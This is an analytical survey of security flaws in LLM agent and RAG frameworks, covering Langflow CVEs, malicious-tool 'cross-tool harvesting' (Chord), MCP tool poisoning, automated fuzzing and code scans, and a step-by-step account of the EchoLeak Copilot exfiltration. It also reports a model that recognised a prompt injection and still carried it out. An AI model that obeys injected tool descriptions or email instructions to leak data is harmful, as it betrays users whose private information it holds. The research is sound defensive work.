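- In 2025, Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) recorded that anyone could send code to it without logging in. Version 1.3.0 fixed this flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.
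- In July 2026, IBM disclosed that any logged-in user could still run code there in versions up to 1.10.0, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026).
- In August 2026, CISA listed CVE-2026-9198, which Field Effect, a security company, describes as a login bypass combined with a code execution flaw. It affects the same versions.

A login requirement does not protect a server if the login itself fails. *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), warns that CVE-2026-9198 lets outsiders run arbitrary code on affected servers with default settings.

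Attackers have exploited both new and old flaws in Langflow. They exploited CVE-2026-33017, which also lets outsiders run code without logging in, within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. In May 2026, CSA Singapore warned in *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) of attacks through CVE-2025-34291, which Langflow had fixed the previous December. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768 on September 1. Attempts to run code on Langflow servers continued in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026).

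An attacker can also take over an account by reading one file. Before version 1.7.1, the part of Langflow that serves profile pictures would return any file the application could open, including the one that holds the key for signing login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. Someone with the key can forge a token. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) advises operators to replace the key after updating, because the update doesn't stop an attacker who already has it.

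CrowdSec, which collects attack data from many networks, saw 275 internet addresses try this between August 19 and August 31, 2026. That count doesn't measure how many attackers there were or how many servers lost data, because one attacker can use many addresses and requests to updated servers fail. CISA's list is stronger evidence because it includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. By late August it contained six other Langflow flaws, but it doesn't record how many servers attackers broke into or what they took.

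## Can one tool steal data from another in the same agent?

A tool supplied by an attacker can steal data from another tool in the same agent. The attacker publishes a useful-looking tool and waits for a developer to install it. In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplied text or requests, and the application's own components did the damage. Here the injected text is the tool's description, which the model always receives, so the attack doesn't depend on a search retrieving anything.

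*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this threat cross-tool harvesting and polluting. A malicious tool harvests data by collecting what another tool uses or produces, and pollutes it by falsifying what another tool receives or returns.

### Why a model calls the malicious tool

The model chooses tools by their descriptions. If one tool is described as preparing the input for another, the model may call it first. LangChain's Yahoo Finance News tool, for example, needs a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. Li and colleagues added a tool described as converting company names to tickers, and the agent called it before fetching the news, even though GPT-4o-mini already knew the tickers and could use the news tool correctly without it.

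An attacker can exploit many tools in a similar way. Some need input in an unusual format, and many take web addresses or JSON, so the attacker can describe a malicious tool as a way to validate that input. The attacker can also describe it as a way to explain errors, or even to check a database query for SQL injection before the agent runs it. To get it called after another tool, the attacker can describe it as a way to check or tidy that tool's results.

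A malicious tool can also replace a legitimate one that does the same job. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen2.5 two search tools, Google Search and a malicious one advertised as optimised for fast responses. The agent chose the malicious tool for all 30 questions.

A developer who reads the tool's code may not see the description that the model will receive. LangChain lets a toolkit, a bundle of related tools, load its tools' descriptions from a remote server at startup. An attacker can publish the code with a harmless description and later serve one that tells the model to always use the malicious tool before a specific other tool.

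### How data passes through the arguments

LangChain and LlamaIndex don't give a tool direct access to other tools' results or to the agent's conversation. The malicious tool gets the data because the model writes it into the call's arguments. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the target is a tool that finds the nearest airport:

1. A user asks a travel assistant for the airport nearest to a certain city. The assistant already has the user's home address from an earlier task.
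2. The model sees a tool that offers to check locations before a search. The tool's argument schema calls for both the location in the question and the user's current address.
3. The model fills in both and outputs the tool call.
4. The framework runs the tool. Its code sends the address to the attacker's server and returns the location in the right format.
5. The model passes the location to the airport tool and answers the question as usual.

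A malicious tool supplies untrusted text and a channel to the attacker, which are two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The third part is access to private data, and this is all the agent has to provide.

A malicious tool can pollute another tool's input before it runs or its output afterward. In one demonstration, a tool that offered to format YouTube searches replaced a search about a political candidate with one about a scandal. In another, a tool that offered to validate financial data raised a stock price by 10%. These attacks only produce false answers, but polluting the input of a tool that changes files or records could cause data loss. According to the project page for *Les Dissonances*, polluting attacks on LangChain's tool for moving files succeeded in 75% of tests.

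### How Chord tested 66 tools

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to automate these attacks. For each target tool, Chord does the following:

1. It writes questions that require the target tool and generates two malicious tools, one to run before the target and one to run after it.
2. It tests each malicious tool in five rounds, with a fresh agent and a different question each time. If the agent calls the malicious tool in the intended place in fewer than three rounds, Chord rewrites the description and tries again.
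3. If this hijacking works, Chord adds an argument for data that the target handles and runs five more rounds to see whether the model fills it in.
4. It runs another five rounds to see whether the malicious tool can falsify the target's input or output.

Chord used GPT-4o by default. The researchers collected 281 tools from the two frameworks' public repositories between October 2024 and March 2025. They tested the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

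| Framework | Tools tested | Hijacked | Data harvested | Results polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 (73%) | 27 (73%) | 22 (59%) |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 (79%) | 21 (72%) | 23 (79%) |
| Both | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) | 45 (68%) |

Li and colleagues hijacked 50 of the 66 tools. Their results table shows that harvesting worked on 48 tools and polluting on 45. They round these shares of all 66 down to 75%, 72% and 68%. Their introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the hijacked tools, which contradicts the table because it would mean that harvesting worked on 36 tools and polluting on 34, or 55% and 52% of all 66. The table's counts are 96% and 90% of the 50 hijacked tools.

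An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five rounds in either position. This lenient threshold made little difference to the hijacking results. According to the project page, Chord hijacked 25 LangChain tools from the earlier position, each in at least four of the five rounds. The threshold mattered more for polluting, since only about half of the vulnerable tools were polluted in more than one round. The project page also lists 27 LlamaIndex tools hijacked from the earlier position, while the paper lists 22, so the true total may be higher than 50.

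The harvested data included private information, such as medical searches, home addresses and the contents of documents, but also non-private information, such as research topics and the names of public companies. One of the LangChain tools counted as having its data harvested only makes the agent pause.

### Other models and existing protections

Li and colleagues tried the malicious LangChain tools on two more models. The table gives the average hijacking rates.

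| Model | Malicious tool runs before the target | Malicious tool runs after the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

According to the paper, models with stronger reasoning are usually more vulnerable because they better understand how the two tools fit together. Llama 4 Scout often called both tools at once or wrote invalid calls, so the attack's low success rate on it is partly due to poor tool use. But Chord had used GPT-4o to generate and tune the malicious tools, which gave the attack an advantage on that model.

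They then tested four protections on ten of the hijacked tools. AirGap removes unnecessary data from a call's arguments. A tool filter asks a model to keep only the tools that the question requires. Spotlighting puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. A detector scans the results for injected instructions. Each cell gives two success rates, first when the malicious tool comes before the target and then when it comes after.

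| Protection | Hijacking | Harvesting | Polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 73% | 49% / 46% | 18% / 41% |
| AirGap | 66% / 74% | 55% / 44% | 11% / 47% |
| Tool filter | 67% / 57% | 51% / 61% | 13% / 43% |
| Spotlighting | 60% / 79% | 59% / 40% | 19% / 35% |
| Detector | 77% / 76% | 50% / 61% | 20% / 29% |

No protection lowered all six rates. Each hijacking rate comes from at most 50 attempts, so many of the differences may be due to chance. Spotlighting and the detector look for instructions in tool results, but these malicious tools return only plausible data. AirGap lets the harvested data through because the data appears relevant to the question. The tool filter removed many of the malicious tools, but it sometimes removed the legitimate one too. A malicious tool could also get past the filter if it was described as necessary.

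Li and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on two systems that plan an agent's work in advance. IsolateGPT runs each tool separately, but its planner reads the tool descriptions. In all ten trials, it scheduled a malicious tool to process the result of a taxi-fare tool. IsolateGPT asks the user before one tool can access another's data, so the theft would still need the user's approval. ACE plans without seeing the descriptions, then matches each step to the tool with the most similar description. It always chose a malicious fare tool over the real one because the malicious tool's description was closer to the wording of the plan.

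### Openly malicious descriptions in 2026

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested a cruder attack on newer software. They connected each agent to a malicious MCP server and a legitimate one that provided tools for files and web requests. In the simplest scenarios, the malicious server's tool descriptions told the model to read a secret file and send it to the attacker. The tests covered 45 scenarios, 18 models, 11 frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework.

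The attack succeeded in 24.2% of cases with LangChain, 24.1% with LlamaIndex and 25.3% with no framework. Success rates varied far more by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

An attack here usually counts as successful if the agent made a harmful call. The attacker's server received the secret in 12.1% of the successful cases. That figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful cases the call went to a dummy tool on the malicious server that recorded the request without forwarding anything.

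None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for malicious content. Shaikh and Montaruli reported this to LangChain, which replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". They also wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. It would probably miss many of Chord's tools, whose descriptions contain an offer of help but no obvious command.

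For the same reason, Claude Fable 5's low rate may not carry over to Chord's attack. A model can refuse an instruction to steal a file and still use a tool presented as a search formatter. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages provide to agents, gives some support for this distinction. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the malicious tool an average of 94% to 100% of the time when the attack exploited how pages register their tools, compared with 0% to 59% when it relied on the wording of descriptions.

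A malicious tool's poisoned description can also change how the model uses a legitimate tool, even if the agent never calls the malicious one. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automated this kind of attack and tested it on 12 models. Shaikh and Montaruli give its success rate as 84.2%.

### How realistic is the installed tool?

All of these experiments begin with the malicious tool already in the agent. Li and colleagues give three reasons why this could happen:

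- Developers often install tools in bundles, as LangChain recommended, and could overlook a malicious tool inside one.
- Outside contributors write many of the tools.
- The frameworks' review guidelines are not designed to catch security threats, and some other platforms, such as Hugging Face, let people publish tools without any review.

As evidence of weak review, Li and colleagues cite dozens of exploitable flaws that other researchers had found in community-contributed tools. Those flaws were mistakes, however, and Li and colleagues don't report finding a deliberately malicious tool in either framework's repository or getting one accepted.

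The assumption is easier to defend for MCP servers, which LangChain and LlamaIndex agents can also use. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 67,057 servers in five registries that accept submissions from users. The security vendor OX Security examined 15,465 listed servers for The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) and found no vetting by the registries. Six of the servers' addresses were on expired domains. Anyone could buy one of these domains for $4 to $12 a year and receive requests from agents still set up to use the server.

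Malicious servers are already in circulation. The Hacker News (2025) reported what researchers described as the first, an npm package called postmark-mcp that imitated an official tool for sending email. According to Koi Security, which discovered it, the package worked properly for 15 versions before version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. Reviewing the tool only at installation would not have caught the problem.

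More cases followed in 2026. Straiker, another security company, found a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring listed among genuine servers in a public registry. Island reported about 800 fake MCP servers and skills (packages of instructions and code for agents). The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. The attackers' wallets received about $49,900, but nobody has published a count of victims.

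These cases show that attackers publish malicious tools and that some people install them, but not that attackers use Chord's method. Postmark-mcp stole email through its own code, and the fake exchange servers launched malware before the agent called any tool. An attacker whose code runs on the victim's computer can often take files and keys directly, without manipulating the model. Chord's method matters more when the tool runs on the attacker's own server, where it receives only what the model sends, or when the attacker wants the theft to look like normal use.

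The 75% figure is the share of the 66 target tools that counted as vulnerable, and most of those tools could be working exactly as intended. A search tool, for example, counted as vulnerable if GPT-4o would call a malicious helper before or after it, and Chord generated that helper specifically for the tool. The chance that an agent will lose data also depends on how many agents contain a malicious tool aimed at another of their tools, which nobody has measured. If one agent in 1,000 contained such a tool, and the attack worked on 75% of those agents, fewer than one in 1,000 would be affected.

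## How often are default framework examples exploitable?

No published audit appears to have measured this directly by attacking a representative sample of unmodified quick starts, templates and cookbook examples from LangChain, LlamaIndex and similar frameworks. The nearest studies attacked a single chatbot, a set of public applications or a collection of tools. Others scanned source code or counted known flaws. The reported rates range from under 2% to 100%, mostly because the studies measured different things.

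### What a direct measurement would need

The missing figure is the share of a framework's official examples that an attacker can exploit when a developer runs them unchanged. To measure it, an audit would have to specify:

- the examples, such as everything in LangChain's Python documentation on a certain date
- the attacker's access, such as typing into the application, planting a document or publishing a tool
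- the attacker's goal, such as reading another user's records
- the model and the number of attempts allowed

The number of examples that count as exploitable could depend heavily on which attack goal an audit tests. A planted document can mislead LangChain's RAG tutorial chain, but the chain has no tools and its knowledge base is a public blog post, so there is no private data to lose. The Python SQL tutorial gives the model a read-write database connection. Both examples might fail an audit that counted false answers, but only the SQL example could fail one that counted data loss.

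Running an example unchanged also puts nobody else at risk, because a tutorial normally runs on the developer's own computer, with sample data and a single user. If that user deletes the tables of the Chinook sample database, no customers are harmed. The audit would therefore have to assume that the developer puts the example online and connects it to real data, but keeps its prompts, settings and permissions.

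Even a perfect audit of examples would not give the share of vulnerable applications, because developers use some examples far more than others. If only one of a framework's ten published examples is exploitable but 60% of developers start from it, up to 60% of the resulting applications could inherit the flaw.

### The nearest measurements

Four studies covered earlier come closest to answering this question, and the table gives one result from each. De Stefano and colleagues wrote *Rag 'n Roll*, Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, and Li and colleagues built Chord.

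| Study | Sample | Default configuration? | Attacker's access | Success means | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro and colleagues | One test job site | Default prompt, but full database permissions set by the researchers | Types into the chatbot | The chatbot deletes, changes or reveals records | GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 30 of 30 runs (100%) for each attack |
| De Stefano and colleagues | One LangChain bot, 119 questions | Yes, for chunking and retrieval | Plants one unprepared document | The reply gives only the false answer | Llama3-8B, 2024 | 23 of 119 questions (19%) |
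| Liu and colleagues | 51 public applications | No, developers had built their own | Types into the application | The attacker's code or SQL runs | Whatever each application used, up to 2024 | 17 of 51 applications (33%) |
| Li and colleagues | 66 LangChain and LlamaIndex tools | Framework tools, plus a malicious one | Supplies a tool that the developer installs | The agent calls the malicious tool in at least one of five rounds | GPT-4o, 2024–25 | 50 of 66 tools (76%) |

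Only the first two studies used something like a framework's default configuration, and each tested one application. The job site comes closest to an official example, since its chatbot is about ten lines of code around LangChain's ready-made chain. But its database account had permission to change everything in the database, and developers have to choose that account themselves.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

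The simple average of the four rates is 57%, but it isn't meaningful because the studies counted different things (runs, questions, applications and tools). Pooling the counts gives 120 successes in 266 trials, or 45%, but that rate depends on how many trials each study recorded. If Pedro and colleagues had repeated their attack 300 times instead of 30, with the same success rate, the pooled rate would have risen to 73% without anyone testing another application.

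The outcomes differ too, from a false answer in a chatbot's reply to an attacker running code on a server.

Even a single rate from the table is less precise than it looks. A 95% Wilson interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a proportion. For an observed proportion p from n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The share for 17 of 51 applications is 33%, with a confidence interval of about 22% to 47%. If the 51 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere in that range.

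The applications Liu and colleagues tested were not a random sample, and the formula can't correct for that. Their attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications they found by searching public code for risky functions (58%), but only three of the 27 from app directories and social networks (11%). The overall figure of 33% therefore depends on how many of each kind they found.

The 30 successes in 30 runs have a different problem, which is that they all came from one job site. If the runs are treated as independent, the interval for the success rate is 89% to 100%, so the attack works reliably on that site. The runs were not really independent, though, because the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum. As a sample of applications, the job site is one success out of one, and the interval is 21% to 100%.

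### Attacks on 20 popular agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LLMSmith, ran a larger test of complete applications in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. They built AgentFuzz, a program that writes prompts, monitors how an application responds, and revises the prompts until one reaches a dangerous function. This automated trial and error is called fuzzing.

AgentFuzz works in four steps:

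1. It searches the application's code for sinks and for the call chains that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of the classes and functions along each path and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the application came to the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code stopped it, AgentFuzz works out what input would satisfy the condition and puts that into the request.
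4. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks whether it arrives intact.

In one popular agent, for example, a document-search tool passed part of the search text to Python's `eval` function, but only if the text contained a certain label. A random request would almost never include the label. AgentFuzz could read the condition in the code and add the label to its request.

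The researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM" and "AI Agent", sorted the results by stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), and kept 20 applications that had more than 1,000 stars and offered a web service. They chose web services because attackers can reach them, so the sample leans towards risky software. All 20 applications ran on GPT-4o, and the attacker could only send prompts.

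AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the 20 applications (70%, Wilson interval 48% to 85%), including AutoGPT, Langflow and DB-GPT. The researchers then manually replaced the harmless test commands with real attacks, and all 34 flaws proved exploitable. Fourteen needed prompt injection to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and five needed tricks to escape restrictions on the code, so at least 15 needed neither.

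All seven applications with fewer than 10,000 stars had at least one flaw, compared with seven of the 13 with more. The sample is small, but it suggests that studying only the best-known projects could understate how common these flaws are.

The count of flaws is probably a little low. AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the applications called a dangerous function, spending at most five minutes on each. The researchers checked 83 of the places it cleared and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only in a later exchange. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about nine more flaws in the rest. In 78 of the other 82 places, the attacker could not control what reached the function, and in the remaining four, strict input checks blocked an attack.

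A count of suspicious code paths can be misleading. LLMSmith, which looks for such paths without running the application, reported 342 problems in the same 20 applications. Only ten were real, and it missed 25 of the 35 flaws that the researchers had verified.

These 20 applications were finished products with their own code, so the 70% figure is not the rate at which framework examples are exploitable. The tests do suggest what an audit of examples would require. AgentFuzz used an average of 3.5 hours of processor time and at most $6.90 in model calls per application, and a person had to prepare each application for testing.

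*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 real-world applications with 185 injected tasks and found them more vulnerable than the applications researchers usually build for experiments. It also found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones. If the difference in vulnerability holds generally, results from purpose-built test applications such as the job site do not necessarily exaggerate the danger.

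### A scan of 4,772 code repositories

Running an application takes preparation, which limits how many a study can cover. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, analysed source code without running it. Their program, also called TaintP2X, treats everything a model outputs as untrusted and follows it through the code:

1. It finds the places where an application receives a model's reply. It recognises the standard interfaces of 49 model providers and 48 third-party libraries, including LangChain, and uses a language model to identify code that developers have wrapped around them.
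2. It traces the reply to any of 236 functions that run code, open files, query databases or send data over a network.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, discards paths that an attacker couldn't use, either because users can't influence the prompt or because the code already checks the reply.

The researchers collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a connection to a model and at least one dangerous function. They used TaintP2X to scan the 4,772 with 50 or more stars, and it reported 101 dangerous paths in 75 projects, or 1.6% of those scanned. Of these, 74 ended in running code or commands, 15 in reading or writing files, nine in web requests, two in email and one in a database query.

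Not all of the reported paths are confirmed flaws. He and colleagues submitted 40 reports to the projects' maintainers, who confirmed seven and fixed five, though unanswered reports could still be correct. In a separate breakdown of TaintP2X's results, the researchers judged 78 of 114 flagged items correct, but they don't explain how those items relate to the 101 paths.

Two of the projects had protections that failed. AnyNode, an add-on for the visual workflow program ComfyUI, ran Python code from a model after checking it against a list of forbidden functions. The researchers got it to write a file using a function that was not on the list. The coding agent gpt-engineer checked that each file path began with its working folder, but the rest of the path could lead back out, so the model could create files elsewhere on the computer.

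The gap between TaintP2X's 1.6% and AgentFuzz's 70% comes mostly from what each team sampled. AgentFuzz's applications all took prompts over the web and averaged 41 dangerous calls each. The TaintP2X scan included any repository that contained both a model connection and a dangerous function, even if nothing linked the two.

TaintP2X also misses some flaws. It found 27 (77%) of 35 known flaws, many of them in old versions of LangChain and LlamaIndex. If it missed flaws at the same rate in the large scan, correcting for this would raise the share of vulnerable projects to only about 2%, and removing false alarms would lower it.

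Some of the paths that He and colleagues did not submit were in test or demonstration code, which they considered harmless to production systems. An audit of default examples would need to count the demonstration code, although setting it aside makes sense for a team choosing which flaws to report first.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that developers can run before deploying an agent. It checks Python code for dangerous functions inside tools, and also looks for exposed passwords and for MCP settings that grant too much access. In a test on 22 samples containing 42 flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Of the general-purpose scanners tested, Semgrep found 10 flaws and Bandit found 11.

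The 42 flaws don't measure how common flaws are, because the researchers built the test set to contain them. They recreated known vulnerabilities, including two in LangChain, and added patterns from production code and attacks on MCP settings. The test measures how well AGENT AUDIT finds flaws known to be present. The scanner would still be a quick first pass over a framework's examples, since it scans about 25,000 lines a second. However, it follows data only within a single function, and it reports passwords with less confidence when they are in example files.

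### How many catalogued flaws involve a model?

Public vulnerability databases contain thousands of records for AI software, but most of these flaws don't involve prompt injection. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the ones that do. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records from three public databases for the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a site that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. Five researchers then read the records and traced how each attack worked.

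The researchers kept 116 records in a dataset called LiLCVE and judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to language models. In 41 of the 116, the attack works only if a language model takes part, for instance by writing a harmful query or choosing a tool. The other 75 are flaws in AI software that an attacker can exploit without involving the model, such as a server letting users write files anywhere.

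| What the model does in the attack | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the application runs | 20 |
| Writes a database query that the application runs | 7 |
| Chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 |
| Writes content that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| Writes output that the application parses unsafely | 3 |

Twenty-one of the 41 flaws are rated critical, a larger share than in the groups of other flaws Ma and colleagues compared them with. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how much larger the share is.

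The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the records, but that figure is not the probability of being exploited. A database of known flaws has no entries for software that nobody has examined, and an unsafe example that works as documented may never get one. The flaw in a single record can affect thousands of applications or none.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the LiLCVE flaws, using five agents with four models each. On average, the agents' first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower than on ordinary software flaws. In 16 of the 20 agent-model combinations, the agent failed on every flaw in at least one of three categories: queries, tool use and unsafe display. Most of the failed repairs either left the flaw open or stopped the software from working as intended. A developer who copies such a flaw from an example therefore can't rely on an agent to fix it.

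### The study of 529 flaws and 63,243 public services

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied the wider range of open-source software for building and running AI applications. They searched GitHub for related projects with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year. They removed tutorials, books and other teaching material, which excluded most of what a study of default examples would examine.

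They then gathered reported flaws from vulnerability databases, huntr and four security companies, and kept 529 of them across 77 projects. Of these, 41 were in agent frameworks and 21 in RAG frameworks, compared with 210 in user-facing applications and 124 in tools for monitoring and managing models.

Most of the 529 flaws were familiar ones, such as reading files outside the permitted folder or failing to check a user's permissions. Only 24, or 4.5%, came from trusting a model's output. Of those, 11 led to code execution, five to database attacks, four to file access, three to scripts running in a browser and one to forged requests from the server. This share is higher than in LiLCVE's source records, partly because the two teams started with different software and inclusion rules.

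For the second part of the study, Wang, Zhao and colleagues selected 233 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet, spread across 21 projects. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to find 353,211 addresses that appeared to run one of the projects. Of these, 63,243 responded. The researchers read each service's version number where they could and compared it with the versions listed in vulnerability advisories.

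By this method, 28,870 services, or 45.6%, had at least one known flaw. Ollama (which runs models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a tool for building AI applications) accounted for 91.6% of them. LangChain and LlamaIndex were not among the eight most common projects. Both are libraries that run inside other programs, so a scan that identifies products by their web pages would generally not find them.

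The 45.6% is the share of services running an affected version. The researchers didn't attack any of them. Some might have the vulnerable feature turned off or be protected in another way, and services with no known flaws might still have undiscovered ones. The figure reflects how slowly operators install updates more than how safe the software was when they first set it up.

The study's figure for exposed data also needs correcting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted 133,411 pairs of one service and one flaw affecting it, and report that 18.1% put sensitive datasets at risk. Their own counts give 14,731 such pairs, which is 11% of the total. The 18.1% is a share of the 81,294 pairs that threaten models, data or computing resources.

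### Do developers copy the examples?

The risk from unsafe examples depends on how developers use them. No study appears to have measured how often developers copy an official example into a public application, but several provide indirect evidence.

Liu and colleagues searched public code and then broke into 14 applications, which shows that some developers put a framework's ready-made functions online without adequate protection. But the search didn't show whether those developers had started from a tutorial or what they had changed. The total number of developers who used the functions is also unknown, so we can't say what share did so unsafely.

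Other developers add their own protections. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that agent developers tend to rely on instructions in the prompt even where a check in code would work. Microsoft, for example, instructed TaskWeaver's planning model to reject risky requests. BiSheng's developers used code to restrict one dangerous function to certain numeric values, and the restriction worked. Many developers had no protection at all, according to He and colleagues, who give no figure.

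A more direct test would be to search public code for distinctive wording from an official example, such as its system prompt, then check which matching programs are online and what permissions they have.

### Who is responsible for an unsafe example?

Critics of the frameworks argue that developers may build products from the official examples as well as learn from them. A developer who needs a database chatbot may take the official one because it already works, and keep its prompt, connection and permissions. If the example relies on an instruction to stop the model from deleting records, the product will too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a framework's defaults are secure, because many of these systems were designed for experiments on a local computer and lack adequate access controls.

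LangChain's documentation and its replies to researchers contain the main counterarguments. One is that the examples are meant for teaching. The Python SQL tutorial states that its tools are not meant for production and advises developers to restrict the database account. A short example is also easier to understand than one that includes logins, permission checks and approval steps. A careful reader can learn from the warning what to change, but it doesn't protect the users of an application whose developer ignored it.

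Safer code need not make the lesson much harder, either. LangChain's JavaScript and Python versions of this tutorial teach the same thing, but the JavaScript version rejects queries that change data, while the Python version relies on the prompt to prevent them.

Maintainers can also point out that some dangerous features are opt-in. LangChain's dataframe agent, for example, won't start until the developer turns on an option with "dangerous" in its name. But the Python SQL tutorial uses a read-write connection without asking the developer to choose one, and LangGraph loads checkpoints less safely unless developers turn on strict mode.

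Stricter defaults can make a framework less useful. Liu and colleagues note that tight restrictions on code written by a model could break features that users want. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied 221 flaws in agent applications and how developers responded to them. They concluded that fixing such flaws involves unavoidable trade-offs.

The maintainers' strongest argument is that LangChain can't write permission rules for every application, because only the developer knows which employees may read salaries or which customers may see a particular order. For such rules, it is hard to dispute LangChain's reply to Shaikh and Montaruli that validation did not belong in its library.

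Framework developers can't know the rules of every company that will use their code, but that is a weaker defence of defaults that don't depend on those rules. For instance, they can make a question-answering example read-only without knowing who will use it. Their examples can also show where developers should add their own rules. LangChain's financial-assistant example does this by keeping the user's ID out of the model's control, so a developer who copies the example also copies the protection.

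## Has this caused data loss in real deployments?

Live chatbots have disclosed real customers' data, but the known cases mostly involve researchers and hired testers who were looking for flaws. There is much less public evidence that criminals have used prompt injection to take data from a RAG application.

News reports and paper titles often blur the difference between malicious incidents, researchers' demonstrations and authorised tests. In a confirmed malicious incident, an attacker acts without permission and a victim loses something. When a researcher demonstrates a flaw in a live product, loss was possible, but there may be no victim. In an authorised test, the owner has agreed to the attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has "real-world" in its subtitle, although Microsoft found no attack on a customer.

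### Malicious use in 2026

Attackers have begun planting instructions where AI agents will read them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The attack enters through a web page, relies on whatever tool lets the agent pay, and targets money rather than data. Finding the text doesn't show that any agent paid.

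A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack, which is evidence of intent but not of a theft.

In the clearest case of deliberate use, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). In December 2026 the company said it would stop. Its statement confirms the attempt but doesn't establish how much data, if any, the agents sent back.

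Other crimes involve AI agents but not prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attacker who used a team of agents to steal login details for money. The agents belonged to the attacker and did what the attacker wanted. The postmark-mcp package stole email through its own code, and the attackers who broke into Langflow servers sent requests to them directly. These cases had real victims, but they provide little evidence of how often injected text causes a loss.

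### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), found in Microsoft's Copilot, is the best-documented flaw of this kind in a widely used RAG application. Copilot isn't built with LangChain, but it works in much the same way. It searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to a model, which at the time was GPT-4.

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at the security company Aim used one to get data out:

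1. The attacker sends a long email whose instructions appear to be for the employee. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's prompt injection detector lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an ordinary topic, such as taking leave, and the search retrieves part of the email.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it in the address of an image.
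4. The employee's browser requests the image. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of them belonged to a Teams service that passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The second step depends on retrieval, so the researchers covered many topics in one email to improve their chances. Each section had a heading on a different subject, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions. An application that splits the email into chunks would then have a separate chunk to match each kind of question.

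They had also considered changing the spelling in each copy. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, random spelling changes lowered the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to as low as 0.7, so the copies could match a wider range of questions. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the copies to it. The simpler method worked for various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

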